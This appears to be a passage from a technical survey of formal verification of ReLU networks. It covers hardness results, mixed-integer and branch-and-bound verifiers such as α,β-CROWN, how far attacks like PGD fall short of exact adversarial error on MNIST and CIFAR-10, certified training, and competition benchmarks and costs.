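A network built this way has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, and with it every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

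The extra terms are essential. Katz and colleagues required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε, where ε here is a tiny number, to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but Manino and colleagues note that every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition. Setting all variables to 0.5 would then appear to satisfy any 3-SAT formula, because the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5. The error affected only the original proof, and later authors repaired it.

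Verifying these networks is as hard as 3-SAT even though a verifier only has to tell a minimum margin of 0 from a minimum of 1 or more. To see why this gap exists, suppose the formula has no solution, and round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded input violates some clause, so that clause's ReLU equals 1 there. Going back to the unrounded input lowers this ReLU by at most the total distance moved, and the t terms add up to exactly that distance. The margin is therefore at least 1 everywhere.

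Simplifying the network doesn't remove the difficulty either. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output and, separately, for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the shape of the input region makes no difference, as long as it has some volume. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) uses another 3-SAT encoding to argue that small random changes to the weights do not make the problem easier.

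Limiting the size of the problem makes verification easier. Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit. For networks with few inputs, a verifier can check every linear piece. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that this is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

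### Why a proof of robustness can be long

"Is there a counterexample?" and "Is the network robust?" always have opposite answers, so an algorithm that decides one question also decides the other. A single input can prove that a counterexample exists, but it can't prove robustness. For the networks built from puzzles, a proof of robustness has to show that a formula has no solution, and no known form of proof is short for every such formula. Robustness questions like these belong to a class called coNP. Most researchers believe that some questions in this class have no short proofs, but this is unproven.

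A finished search tree is a proof of robustness, and its size depends on the network. The tree for Network A in the worked example has three nodes, while proving property 1 of ACAS Xu took tens of thousands of splits.

The SAT ReLU benchmark, with 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, shows the difference in practice. The formulas have up to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses as variables. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each settled all 100 problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. SobolBox, which samples inputs and refines the most promising ones, found solutions to 49 of the 50 satisfiable formulas but proved none of the others unsatisfiable. One of the 51 formulas it left unsolved has a solution, and its failed searches don't indicate which.

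The success of the four complete tools is consistent with the theory, which concerns the worst case. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, but it may have a short proof that none of them satisfies it. Manino and colleagues describe how they made unsatisfiable formulas for a related set of 96 problems. They start with the contradiction "x and not x", then repeatedly replace a clause with two copies, one with "or y" added and the other with "or not y". Anyone who knows the order of the replacements can undo them and return to the contradiction, so a formula with 500 clauses has a refutation of 498 steps. If the competition's formulas came from the same procedure, they all have short proofs, although a verifier still has to find them. The developers also had time to prepare, because *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025)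 describes the same benchmark.

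## An MNIST classifier whose adversarial error was determined exactly

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while a classifier for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, has 784, one for each pixel. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) checked one such classifier on every image in the MNIST test set, allowing an adversary to change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and proved the classifier robust to such changes on all the others.

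The 4.38% is the network's adversarial error, the share of test images that it gets wrong somewhere in the perturbation region, including those it misclassifies unaltered. Nobody had determined this figure exactly for an MNIST classifier before, and with it we can count how many vulnerable images an attack missed.

### Encoding a ReLU with an on/off variable

Tjeng and colleagues translated the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The encoding adds a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off:

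y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),  a = 0 or 1

If a is 0, the third inequality forces y down to 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth together force y to equal z.

With l = −2 and u = 3, the last two inequalities become y ≤ 3a and y ≤ z + 2(1 − a). If z = 1, a cannot be 0, because y would have to be at least 1 and at most 0. So a must be 1, which gives y = 1, the correct output. If z = −1, a cannot be 1, because y would have to be at least 0 and at most −1. So a must be 0, which gives y = 0.

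Each layer's weighted sums are already linear equations, and the limits on the pixels are linear inequalities. The last condition is that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Any solution to the whole system is a counterexample, and if there is none, the network is robust at that image.

### How the solver branches and bounds

Tjeng and colleagues gave these systems to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Such a solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the system into a linear program. For a single ReLU, this gives the triangle relaxation from the worked example. In the instance above, a = 0.4 lets y reach 1.2 at z = 0, where the ReLU's actual output is 0.

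If this easier system has no solution, the network is robust and the search ends after one linear program. If the solver finds a solution in which every a is 0 or 1, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver starts branch and bound. It picks a ReLU whose a is fractional and creates two sub-problems, one with a set to 0 and the other with a set to 1.

### Why tight bounds remove variables

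As in Reluplex, a ReLU needs no split if the bounds already determine its state. The encoding then leaves out the variable a and sets y = z or y = 0. Tight bounds also help with the remaining ReLUs. If we knew only that z lay between −20 and 30, the relaxation would allow y to reach 12 at z = 0 instead of 1.2.

Tjeng and colleagues first bounded each ReLU's input, z, with interval arithmetic, because it is fast, and solved linear programs for tighter bounds only where the interval included both positive and negative values. For example, if interval arithmetic put z between −1 and 4, a linear program might raise the lower limit to 0.5, which would prove that the ReLU is always on. They also dropped any class whose highest possible score was below the lowest possible score of another class.

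The classifier with the 4.38% error has 4,804 ReLUs. For an average image, the bounds proved that 3,130 of them were always off and 1,553 always on, leaving 121 undecided. This reduced the number of conceivable activation patterns from about 10¹⁴⁴⁶ to about 10³⁶.

After that, the search was short. The solver finished without branching for more than 95% of the images, and the hardest image required 1,387 nodes. Images took 3.52 seconds on average, with 3.44 spent calculating bounds and 0.08 searching. The whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

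Tjeng and colleagues deliberately loosened the bounds to see how much they mattered. When they ignored the pixel limits while calculating the bounds, the average time rose to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of preparation. Some earlier verifiers had used symmetric bounds, which in the example above would be −3 and 3 instead of −2 and 3. With symmetric bounds, the average time rose to 4,598 seconds, and verification timed out on 3% of the images. The bounds at a single ReLU may be only slightly looser, but loose bounds in one layer also loosen the bounds in later layers.

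### How much PGD and the earlier certificate missed

Before this work, the best information about the classifier came from PGD on one side and an incomplete verifier on the other. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the percentages convert directly into images:

| Result at ε = 0.1 | Share of test images | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without alteration | 1.89% | 189 |
| Misclassified or broken by PGD | 4.11% | 411 |
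| Exact adversarial error | 4.38% | 438 |
| Not certified by the earlier verifier | 5.82% | 582 |

PGD failed to find a counterexample for 27 images that had one, and the earlier verifier failed to certify 144 images at which the network was robust. When PGD found nothing, the network was robust 99.7% of the time, but that rate is high because most of those images were easy cases. PGD missed 11% of the 249 correctly classified images that had a counterexample.

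Tjeng and colleagues also determined the exact adversarial error of four other networks, so the same comparison is possible for them. Three have the same design as the first classifier, and their developers trained them to be certifiable at larger values of ε. The fourth is a small, fully connected, adversarially trained network.

| Network | ε | PGD | Exact error | Earlier certified limit | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
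|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 43% |

The last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered. At ε = 0.4, PGD missed 976 vulnerable images.

For each vulnerable image, Tjeng and colleagues also measured the distance to the nearest counterexample and ran PGD from one random starting point. PGD nearly always found a counterexample when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. This is probably because counterexamples then occupy only a small part of the region, so fewer starting points lead to one. They noted that someone could exploit this to train a network that only appears robust, and the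 planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench do lie almost at distance ε.

PGD can still miss adversarial examples when given more steps and restarts. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that a network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search with the mixed-integer encoding found an alteration within the same limit of 0.1 that made the network classify the image as a two.

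Gowal and colleagues also trained an MNIST network to be certifiable at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.2, PGD gave an error of 3.90% and the verifier gave an upper bound of 4.48%. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 10.34% and 14.88%. They counted any image they could not settle in time as an error, so some of this gap may come from the verifier.

### Where the exact method ran out of time

Tjeng and colleagues stopped the search after 1,200 seconds per image, and for several networks this left a range instead of an exact figure. The total number of ReLUs was a poor guide to the difficulty:

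| MNIST network, ε = 0.1 | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs per image | Average time | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained to be certifiable | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Same design, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Larger convolutional, trained to be certifiable | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| One hidden layer, trained with another certified method | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |

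The smallest network took the longest to verify. The bounds left most of its ReLUs undecided and ruled out no classes. Many of its weights were close to zero, so Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, and rescaled the others. The error on unaltered images barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%. The upper limit on adversarial error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, although the new limit applies only to the modified network.

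The precision of the result also depends on the solver. On the classifier with the exact result, the free solver GLPK only narrowed the adversarial error to between 3.50% and 7.30%, a weaker lower bound than PGD gave and a weaker upper bound than the earlier verifier gave. All of these results, including the exact ones, assume that rounding errors in the solver did not change any answers.

### Distance from the nearest counterexample

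Another way to measure an attack is to compare its counterexamples' distance from the original image with that of the closest counterexample that exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) makes this comparison for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer.

They started from the attack's result and used Reluplex to narrow the range of possible distances to the nearest counterexample. If the attack had found a counterexample at distance 0.042, for instance, they could check whether one exists within 0.021. A proof that none exists would put the nearest counterexample between 0.021 and 0.042, while finding one would lower the upper limit. They repeated this until the two limits were less than 0.001 apart.

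Their MNIST network had only 72 hidden units. They took ten images and tried to turn each into the nine other digits, which made 90 tasks, and then repeated the tasks on a version of the network with adversarial training. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the results for the tasks that Reluplex finished were:

| Network | Tasks finished | Average distance found by the attack | Average true minimum |
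|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

On average, the nearest counterexample was about 12% closer than the one the attack had found. In many cases it was 30% or 40% closer, because the gradient had initially led the attack away from it. Random restarts did not help much. The attack did better when it began with a small step towards the nearest counterexample, but an attacker would need to know where that is.

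Carlini and colleagues also used the exact distances to test adversarial training. On the 35 tasks that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest counterexample from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. Because these distances are proven, no future attack can overturn the result for those tasks. But on seven of the 35, adversarial training brought the nearest counterexample closer.

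In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) made a much larger comparison, using about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran seven simple and advanced attacks, kept the closest counterexample, and computed the true minimum distance with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. This took about 45,000 processor-core hours. The attacks overestimated the minimum distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. These averages exclude the images that the verifier could not solve to the required precision (12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10), and the attacks may have done worse on those.

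The overestimate was also very regular, so Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting for it and using attacks to estimate robustness where proofs take too much computation. As they acknowledge, this gives no formal guarantee. Suppose the nearest counterexample is at distance 0.098, the attack finds one at 0.102, and ε is 0.1. The attack is only 4% off, but it has found no counterexample within ε, and its user may wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

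### Using branch and bound as an attack

Researchers can also use a verifier's search to look for counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. BaB-Attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches activation patterns instead of moving an image step by step. They tested it on images that AutoAttack and two versions of PGD (each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts) had failed to break and that the verifier α,β-CROWN had failed to certify.

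Verifiers usually split the sub-problem with the worst bound first. This tends to produce a wide, shallow tree, which is a slow way to reach any one complete activation pattern. BaB-Attack goes deep quickly:

1. It splits eight ReLUs at once, which turns each sub-problem into 256 smaller ones, and calculates a lower bound on the margin in each.
2. It discards the sub-problems with positive bounds, since they contain no counterexample. From the others it keeps a limited number, chosen at random with a preference for the lowest bounds, and splits those again.
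3. It passes the most promising sub-problems to a mixed-integer solver. To make them smaller, it fixes further ReLUs in the states they share across a pool of near misses, which are inputs from PGD and other sources whose margins are small but still positive.
4. In parallel, it takes individual near misses, frees the ReLUs on which the pool disagrees, and has the solver look for a lower margin with the other ReLUs fixed.

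Zhang and colleagues compared BaB-Attack with a general mixed-integer solver working on the full problem, giving each one hour per image. The last column of the table shows the share of all vulnerable images that the ordinary attacks missed. The lower figure counts only the counterexamples that BaB-Attack found, and the upper figure assumes that every hard instance has a counterexample.

| Network | ε | Hard instances | Broken by general solver | Broken by BaB-Attack | Missed by ordinary attacks |
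|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 20 | 1.3–2.9% |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 20 | 32 | 1.4–21% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 3 | 0.2–8% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 1 | 0.1–14% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 3 | 6 | 0.3–31% |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 | 0.6–22% |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, or 2.8%, while the general solver broke 56. It was also much faster, averaging 167 seconds per success on MNIST B, compared with 2,210 for the solver. Six other attacks worked directly on the images, and the best of them, a longer run of Square Attack, broke only seven, all from MNIST.

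The tree search explains only part of the improvement. On MNIST B, splitting guided by the verifier's bounds broke six images, and adding the search around near misses raised this to 31. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining attacks that need little compute with a solver that could explore many activation patterns around the attacks' best results.

When BaB-Attack stops without a counterexample, it has not proved robustness. Suppose 100 of the first 256 sub-problems have positive bounds and it keeps 16 of the other 156. It has then dropped 140 unsettled sub-problems, any of which may contain a counterexample. Fixing ReLUs to match the near misses leaves out still more of the region. Zhang and colleagues note that the method would become complete if it went back to everything it had skipped, but that this would often take infeasibly long.

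### How large the gap was

On the networks whose adversarial error Tjeng and colleagues determined exactly, PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the vulnerable images. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran first were much stronger, and on MNIST A they missed at most 2.9%, even at ε = 0.3. A thorough attack can therefore find nearly all the vulnerable images on an ordinary small network, and most of its failures are probably on images where the network is robust.

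We do not know how much of the larger gaps in the table comes from attacks missing vulnerable images. On CIFAR-10 E, the attacks may have missed 0.3% of the vulnerable images or 31%. BaB-Attack's low success rate on the hard instances may mean that the network is robust at most of them, or that their counterexamples are also hard for BaB-Attack to find. The precise measurements all come from networks that a complete verifier could handle, so we cannot use them to determine how often attacks fail on networks that are too difficult to verify.

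## CIFAR-10 classifiers: branch and bound at scale and what it costs

Tjeng and colleagues solved linear programs to find tight bounds for the ReLUs in their MNIST networks. This soon becomes too slow on CIFAR-10, where the images, and usually the networks, are larger. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead gets most of its bounds from matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do very quickly and for thousands of sub-problems at once. CROWN is the underlying bounding method, and α and β are two sets of adjustable numbers that tighten the bounds.

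### Two straight lines around a ReLU

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. CROWN puts the output y between two straight lines:

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

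The second ReLU of network A, the small network worked by hand, has the input z = x − 7. For x between −10 and 10, z lies between −17 and 3, so the lines are

αz ≤ y ≤ 0.15z + 2.55

At z = 0 the real output is 0, and the lines allow anything from 0 to 2.55. At z = −10 the real output is also 0, but with α = 0.5 the lines allow anything from −5 to 1.05.

### Working back from the margin to the input

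With y₁, y₂ and y₃ as the outputs of its three ReLUs, network A has the margin

h = 1 − 0.9y₁ + 1.8y₂ − 0.9y₃

We want a lower bound on h. A large y₁ or y₃ lowers the margin, so we replace each of them with its upper line, which is 0.2(x + 10) for y₁ and 0.1(x + 10) for y₃. A small y₂ lowers the margin, so we replace it with its lower line, α(x − 7). This gives

h ≥ 1 − 0.27(x + 10) + 1.8α(x − 7)

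The right-hand side is linear in x, so its minimum is at one end of the region. With α = 0 the minimum is −4.4, the same as the interval bound. With α = 1 it is −29.6, which is far worse. The best choice is α = 0.15, where the x terms cancel and the bound is −3.59. The triangle relaxation gave the same bound for the whole region, but here we did not need a linear program to find it.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer. It replaces the last layer's ReLUs with lines, writes their inputs in terms of the layer before, replaces that layer's ReLUs, and continues until only the pixel values are left. One calculation then gives the lowest value of the resulting linear formula, as for the linear classifier at the start. The verifier also needs l and u for every ReLU, which it can get by running the same procedure from that ReLU back to the input.

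Researchers are still reducing the computation this step needs. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks during the substitution whether more ReLUs are always on or always off. Those ReLUs need no relaxation, which simplifies the remaining calculation without loosening the bounds.

A large network has a slope α for every undecided ReLU, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient ascent, moving each slightly in the direction that raises the bound. PGD is a similar search that may miss a counterexample if it stops too early, but stopping early here only makes the bound looser, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

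### Multipliers that enforce the splits

After a split, the verifier must also account for the sub-problem covering only part of the region. At node 6 in the tree for network A, x lies between 7 and 8 and the margin is 1 − 0.9(8 − x), so the true minimum is 0.1. Ignoring the restriction on x gave −15.2.

The β in α,β-CROWN corrects this. On node 6, x − 7 is never negative, so subtracting any non-negative multiple of it can only lower the margin:

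h ≥ 1 − 0.9(8 − x) − β(x − 7),  with β ≥ 0

Minimising the right-hand side over the whole region from −10 to 10 therefore gives a valid lower bound for the node. With β = 0 the result is −15.2 again, with β = 0.5 it is −6.7, and with β = 2 it is −3.2. With β = 0.9 the x terms cancel and the result is 0.1, the exact minimum. β is called a Lagrange multiplier. The verifier uses one for each split and adjusts them by gradient ascent together with the slopes.

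The verifier can also use multipliers to detect impossible cases. In network A, the first ReLU is off only if x ≤ 6, and the third is on only if x ≥ 8. If a sub-problem requires both, we can subtract β(6 − x) and β(x − 8) from the margin. These terms add up to −2β, so subtracting them raises the bound by 2β. β has no upper limit, so we can increase it until the bound is positive and the verifier discards the empty case. Xu and colleagues had needed linear programming to detect such cases.

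### Batches, splits and cuts

All sub-problems share the same network weights and differ only in their split ReLUs, their bounds, and their values of α and β. The GPU can therefore stack them into one large batch and do the same multiplications for all of them.

The verifier must also decide which ReLU to split next. One simple rule is to split the ReLU whose relaxation could loosen the bound on the margin the most. At z = 0, the height of the triangle is −lu/(u − l), which is 3.2, 2.55 and 1.8 for the three ReLUs of network A. Multiplying each height by the size of that ReLU's weight in the margin gives 2.88, 4.59 and 1.62, so the rule picks the second ReLU. This splits the region at x = 7 and leads to the three-node proof. Practical rules are more elaborate, and some calculate quick bounds for the possible splits before choosing one.

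α,β-CROWN can also reuse what it has learned from finished sub-problems. Suppose it has proved a sub-problem in which ReLU 1 is on, ReLU 2 is off and ReLU 3 is on. No counterexample has this combination. If a is 1 for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off, as in the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, any remaining counterexample must satisfy

a₁ + (1 − a₂) + a₃ ≤ 2

An inequality like this is called a cutting plane, or cut. It doesn't rule out any part of the other branches of the same tree, since each already differs in at least one of the three states. But if the proof did not depend on ReLU 2, the verifier can leave out that ReLU and use the stronger cut a₁ + a₃ ≤ 1, which may rule out parts of other branches. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes how α,β-CROWN does this. It scores each ReLU's influence to help strengthen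 the cuts and searches several trees to find more. The method can produce hundreds of useful cuts and works on networks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Even these methods fail on many networks. When Melis and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teacher, for example, α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of ten images. Researchers who want certificates therefore usually train the network to be easy to verify, an approach called certified training.

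Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain how certified training differs from adversarial training. Both try to reduce the worst loss in the perturbation region, which takes too much computation to calculate exactly. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point PGD can find, which may be lower than the true worst loss. Certified training uses a loss calculated from an incomplete verifier's bounds, which may be higher than the true worst loss but is never lower.

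The best current methods calculate these bounds with interval arithmetic, even though it is so loose. Many of them mix the two losses. A method called MTL-IBP minimises

w × (certified loss) + (1 − w) × (adversarial loss)

A higher w makes the network easier to verify and usually less accurate on unaltered images. SABR, another method, applies interval arithmetic only to a smaller box around a point that PGD has found.

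### Six networks and 60,000 properties

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network that researchers commonly use for certified training, and TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracies and timeouts. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could still have:

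| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
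| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. At 2/255 the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but we can't tell whether it is less robust. α,β-CROWN left 1,433 of its images undecided, so the range of its possible robust accuracy extends both below and above the narrower network's.

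Timeouts are much rarer at 8/255, although the region is larger. Training for a larger radius probably makes the network simpler, so that fewer ReLUs can change state. Most of the correctly classified images that fail verification at this radius therefore have counterexamples. The narrower network classifies 57.19% of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for some of these, amounting to about 20% of all images.

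Kaulen then selected 60 properties for the competition, ten from each network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. This set is much harder than a random sample. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled the most properties, 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Twenty-one properties were not settled by any tool.

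The selection procedure ensured that α,β-CROWN had already settled 42 of the 60. It had less time in the competition, where the limit averaged six minutes.

### Computing time

Hard properties account for most of the computing time. The 2,994 timeouts, at 1,000 seconds each, used about 832 hours, or almost five weeks on one machine, without producing an answer. Times also varied greatly among the properties that α,β-CROWN did settle, with one proof in the competition taking 1.9 seconds and another 481 seconds.

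In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) report that α,β-CROWN settled 918 of the 929 problems in one set in a total of 1.5 GPU hours. In another set, it settled only 193 of 500 and took 51.7 GPU hours.

The growth of the search tree helps explain these differences. Each time the verifier has to split every open sub-problem, their number doubles. Ten times as much computing time therefore adds only about three levels to a full tree, since 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16. A property that needs twenty more levels would take about a million times as long.

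A short time limit can be enough for comparing training methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos compared such methods by plotting standard accuracy against certified accuracy for many trained networks. When they cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, the same networks came out best. At 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They recommend that developers of training methods aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep raising the time limit to certify a few more images. This is sensible advice for comparing methods, but it doesn't help someone who needs a proof for a particular image whose verification timed out.

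How hard a property is to prove also depends on the verifier. NeuralSAT proved one of the 60 selected properties in 14 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 69 seconds and Vibecheck took 246. Running several verifiers on the same property can therefore save time.

### Memory

Branch and bound has to store every sub-problem it has not yet settled. The smallest CIFAR-10 network of Xu and colleagues has 3,172 ReLUs, so storing a lower and an upper bound for each ReLU at four bytes per number takes about 25 kilobytes per sub-problem. A million unsettled sub-problems would take about 25 gigabytes, before counting any slopes or multipliers, while the GPU that α,β-CROWN used in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory.

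A verifier can keep the waiting sub-problems in the computer's main memory and send them to the GPU in batches, but this takes a lot of main memory. The competition machine had 128 gigabytes. Melis and colleagues used the same amount for certification, twice as much as for training.

### Accuracy given up for provability

Certified training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Networks trained without regard to robustness can label well over 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Kaulen's narrower networks reach 83.54% when trained for changes of 2/255 and 57.19% when trained for 8/255. The 8/255 network therefore mislabels more than two in five unaltered images, which makes it of little practical use regardless of what a verifier can prove about the others.

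Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, but by less. At 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than eight points above the best certified accuracy in the table. The best networks on the RobustBench leaderboard have since passed 70% under AutoAttack at this radius, with more than 90% accuracy on unaltered images. Their developers used much larger networks and extra training data, so not all of the difference comes from the training method.

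These figures are not directly comparable, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. We know the certified network's true robust accuracy to within 1.34 points, but a stronger attack could still lower the figure for an adversarially trained network. Someone who needs good performance on average would probably choose the adversarially trained network, while someone who needs a guarantee for particular inputs has to accept the certified network's lower accuracy.

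Progress has been slow at the larger radius, 8/255. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned old and new training methods equally carefully, all gave broadly similar results there. The original interval method, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, was still among the best for networks with higher standard accuracy. Newer methods brought clearer improvements at the smaller radii on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

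Published accuracies may also be somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose the settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. This does not affect any individual proof, but a verifier could probably certify a smaller share of new images than reported.

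### Limits on size and architecture

In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. How much this shows about verifying large networks depends on what the adversary may change. According to Ladner and colleagues, the properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528. That total counts each pixel's three colour values separately, so the smallest properties probably let just one number vary, as in network A. Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the changes may be. The results show that α,β-CROWN can calculate bounds through a network of this size, but not that it could prove VGG16 robust to changes of 8/255 across the whole image.

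Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. If the input region is small enough, almost every ReLU stays in one state throughout, so even a huge network is nearly linear there.

In the competition's vision transformer benchmark, by contrast, the adversary can change every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1/255, but the networks are tiny. They have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while ordinary vision transformers have millions. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced one type of layer with another that is easier to verify. The two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

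The team also removed images that were easy to verify and images on which PGD found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 remaining properties (61.5%). Because of this filtering, that percentage is not the network's certified accuracy.

Some types of layer are harder than others. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.012 per pixel value. The experiments used about one year of GPU time and 16 years of processor time. König ran the tools with their default settings, whereas developers in the competition can adapt their tools to each benchmark. The table shows how many of the MNIST problems at least one of the three GPU-based verifiers settled:

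| Type of MNIST network | Problems | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2,500 | 2,308 | 92% |
| ReLU with max pooling | 400 | 128 | 32% |
| Tanh | 600 | 319 | 53% |
| Sigmoid | 600 | 307 | 51% |

On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, the same three verifiers settled 2,364 of 2,500 problems, 2,262 with counterexamples and only 102 with proofs. Most of the networks were not robust at this radius, and finding a counterexample is usually much easier than proving robustness, so the high total doesn't mean the verifiers performed better here.

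These limits affect which networks researchers study. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) used a four-layer network partly because it was small enough to verify easily. Results about certified robustness therefore come mostly from networks that are unusually small or trained to be verifiable, and the results may not apply to the networks people use.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

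Changing the order of the search can save time. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each open sub-problem by how likely it is to contain a counterexample. The score rises as the bound becomes more negative. It also rises with the number of splits already made, because a very negative bound is then less likely to come from a loose relaxation. The paper's verifier, ABONN, mostly explores sub-problems with high scores but sometimes tries others, in case the scores are misleading. On CIFAR-10, it was up to 24.7 times as fast as the other verifiers in the comparison.

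A related verifier, Oliva, uses a similar score. One version always takes the most promising sub-problem, while another chooses more randomly at first and gradually favors the most promising ones. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) reports that Oliva was up to 80 times as fast as existing methods on CIFAR-10. Both figures are the largest speedups, not averages.

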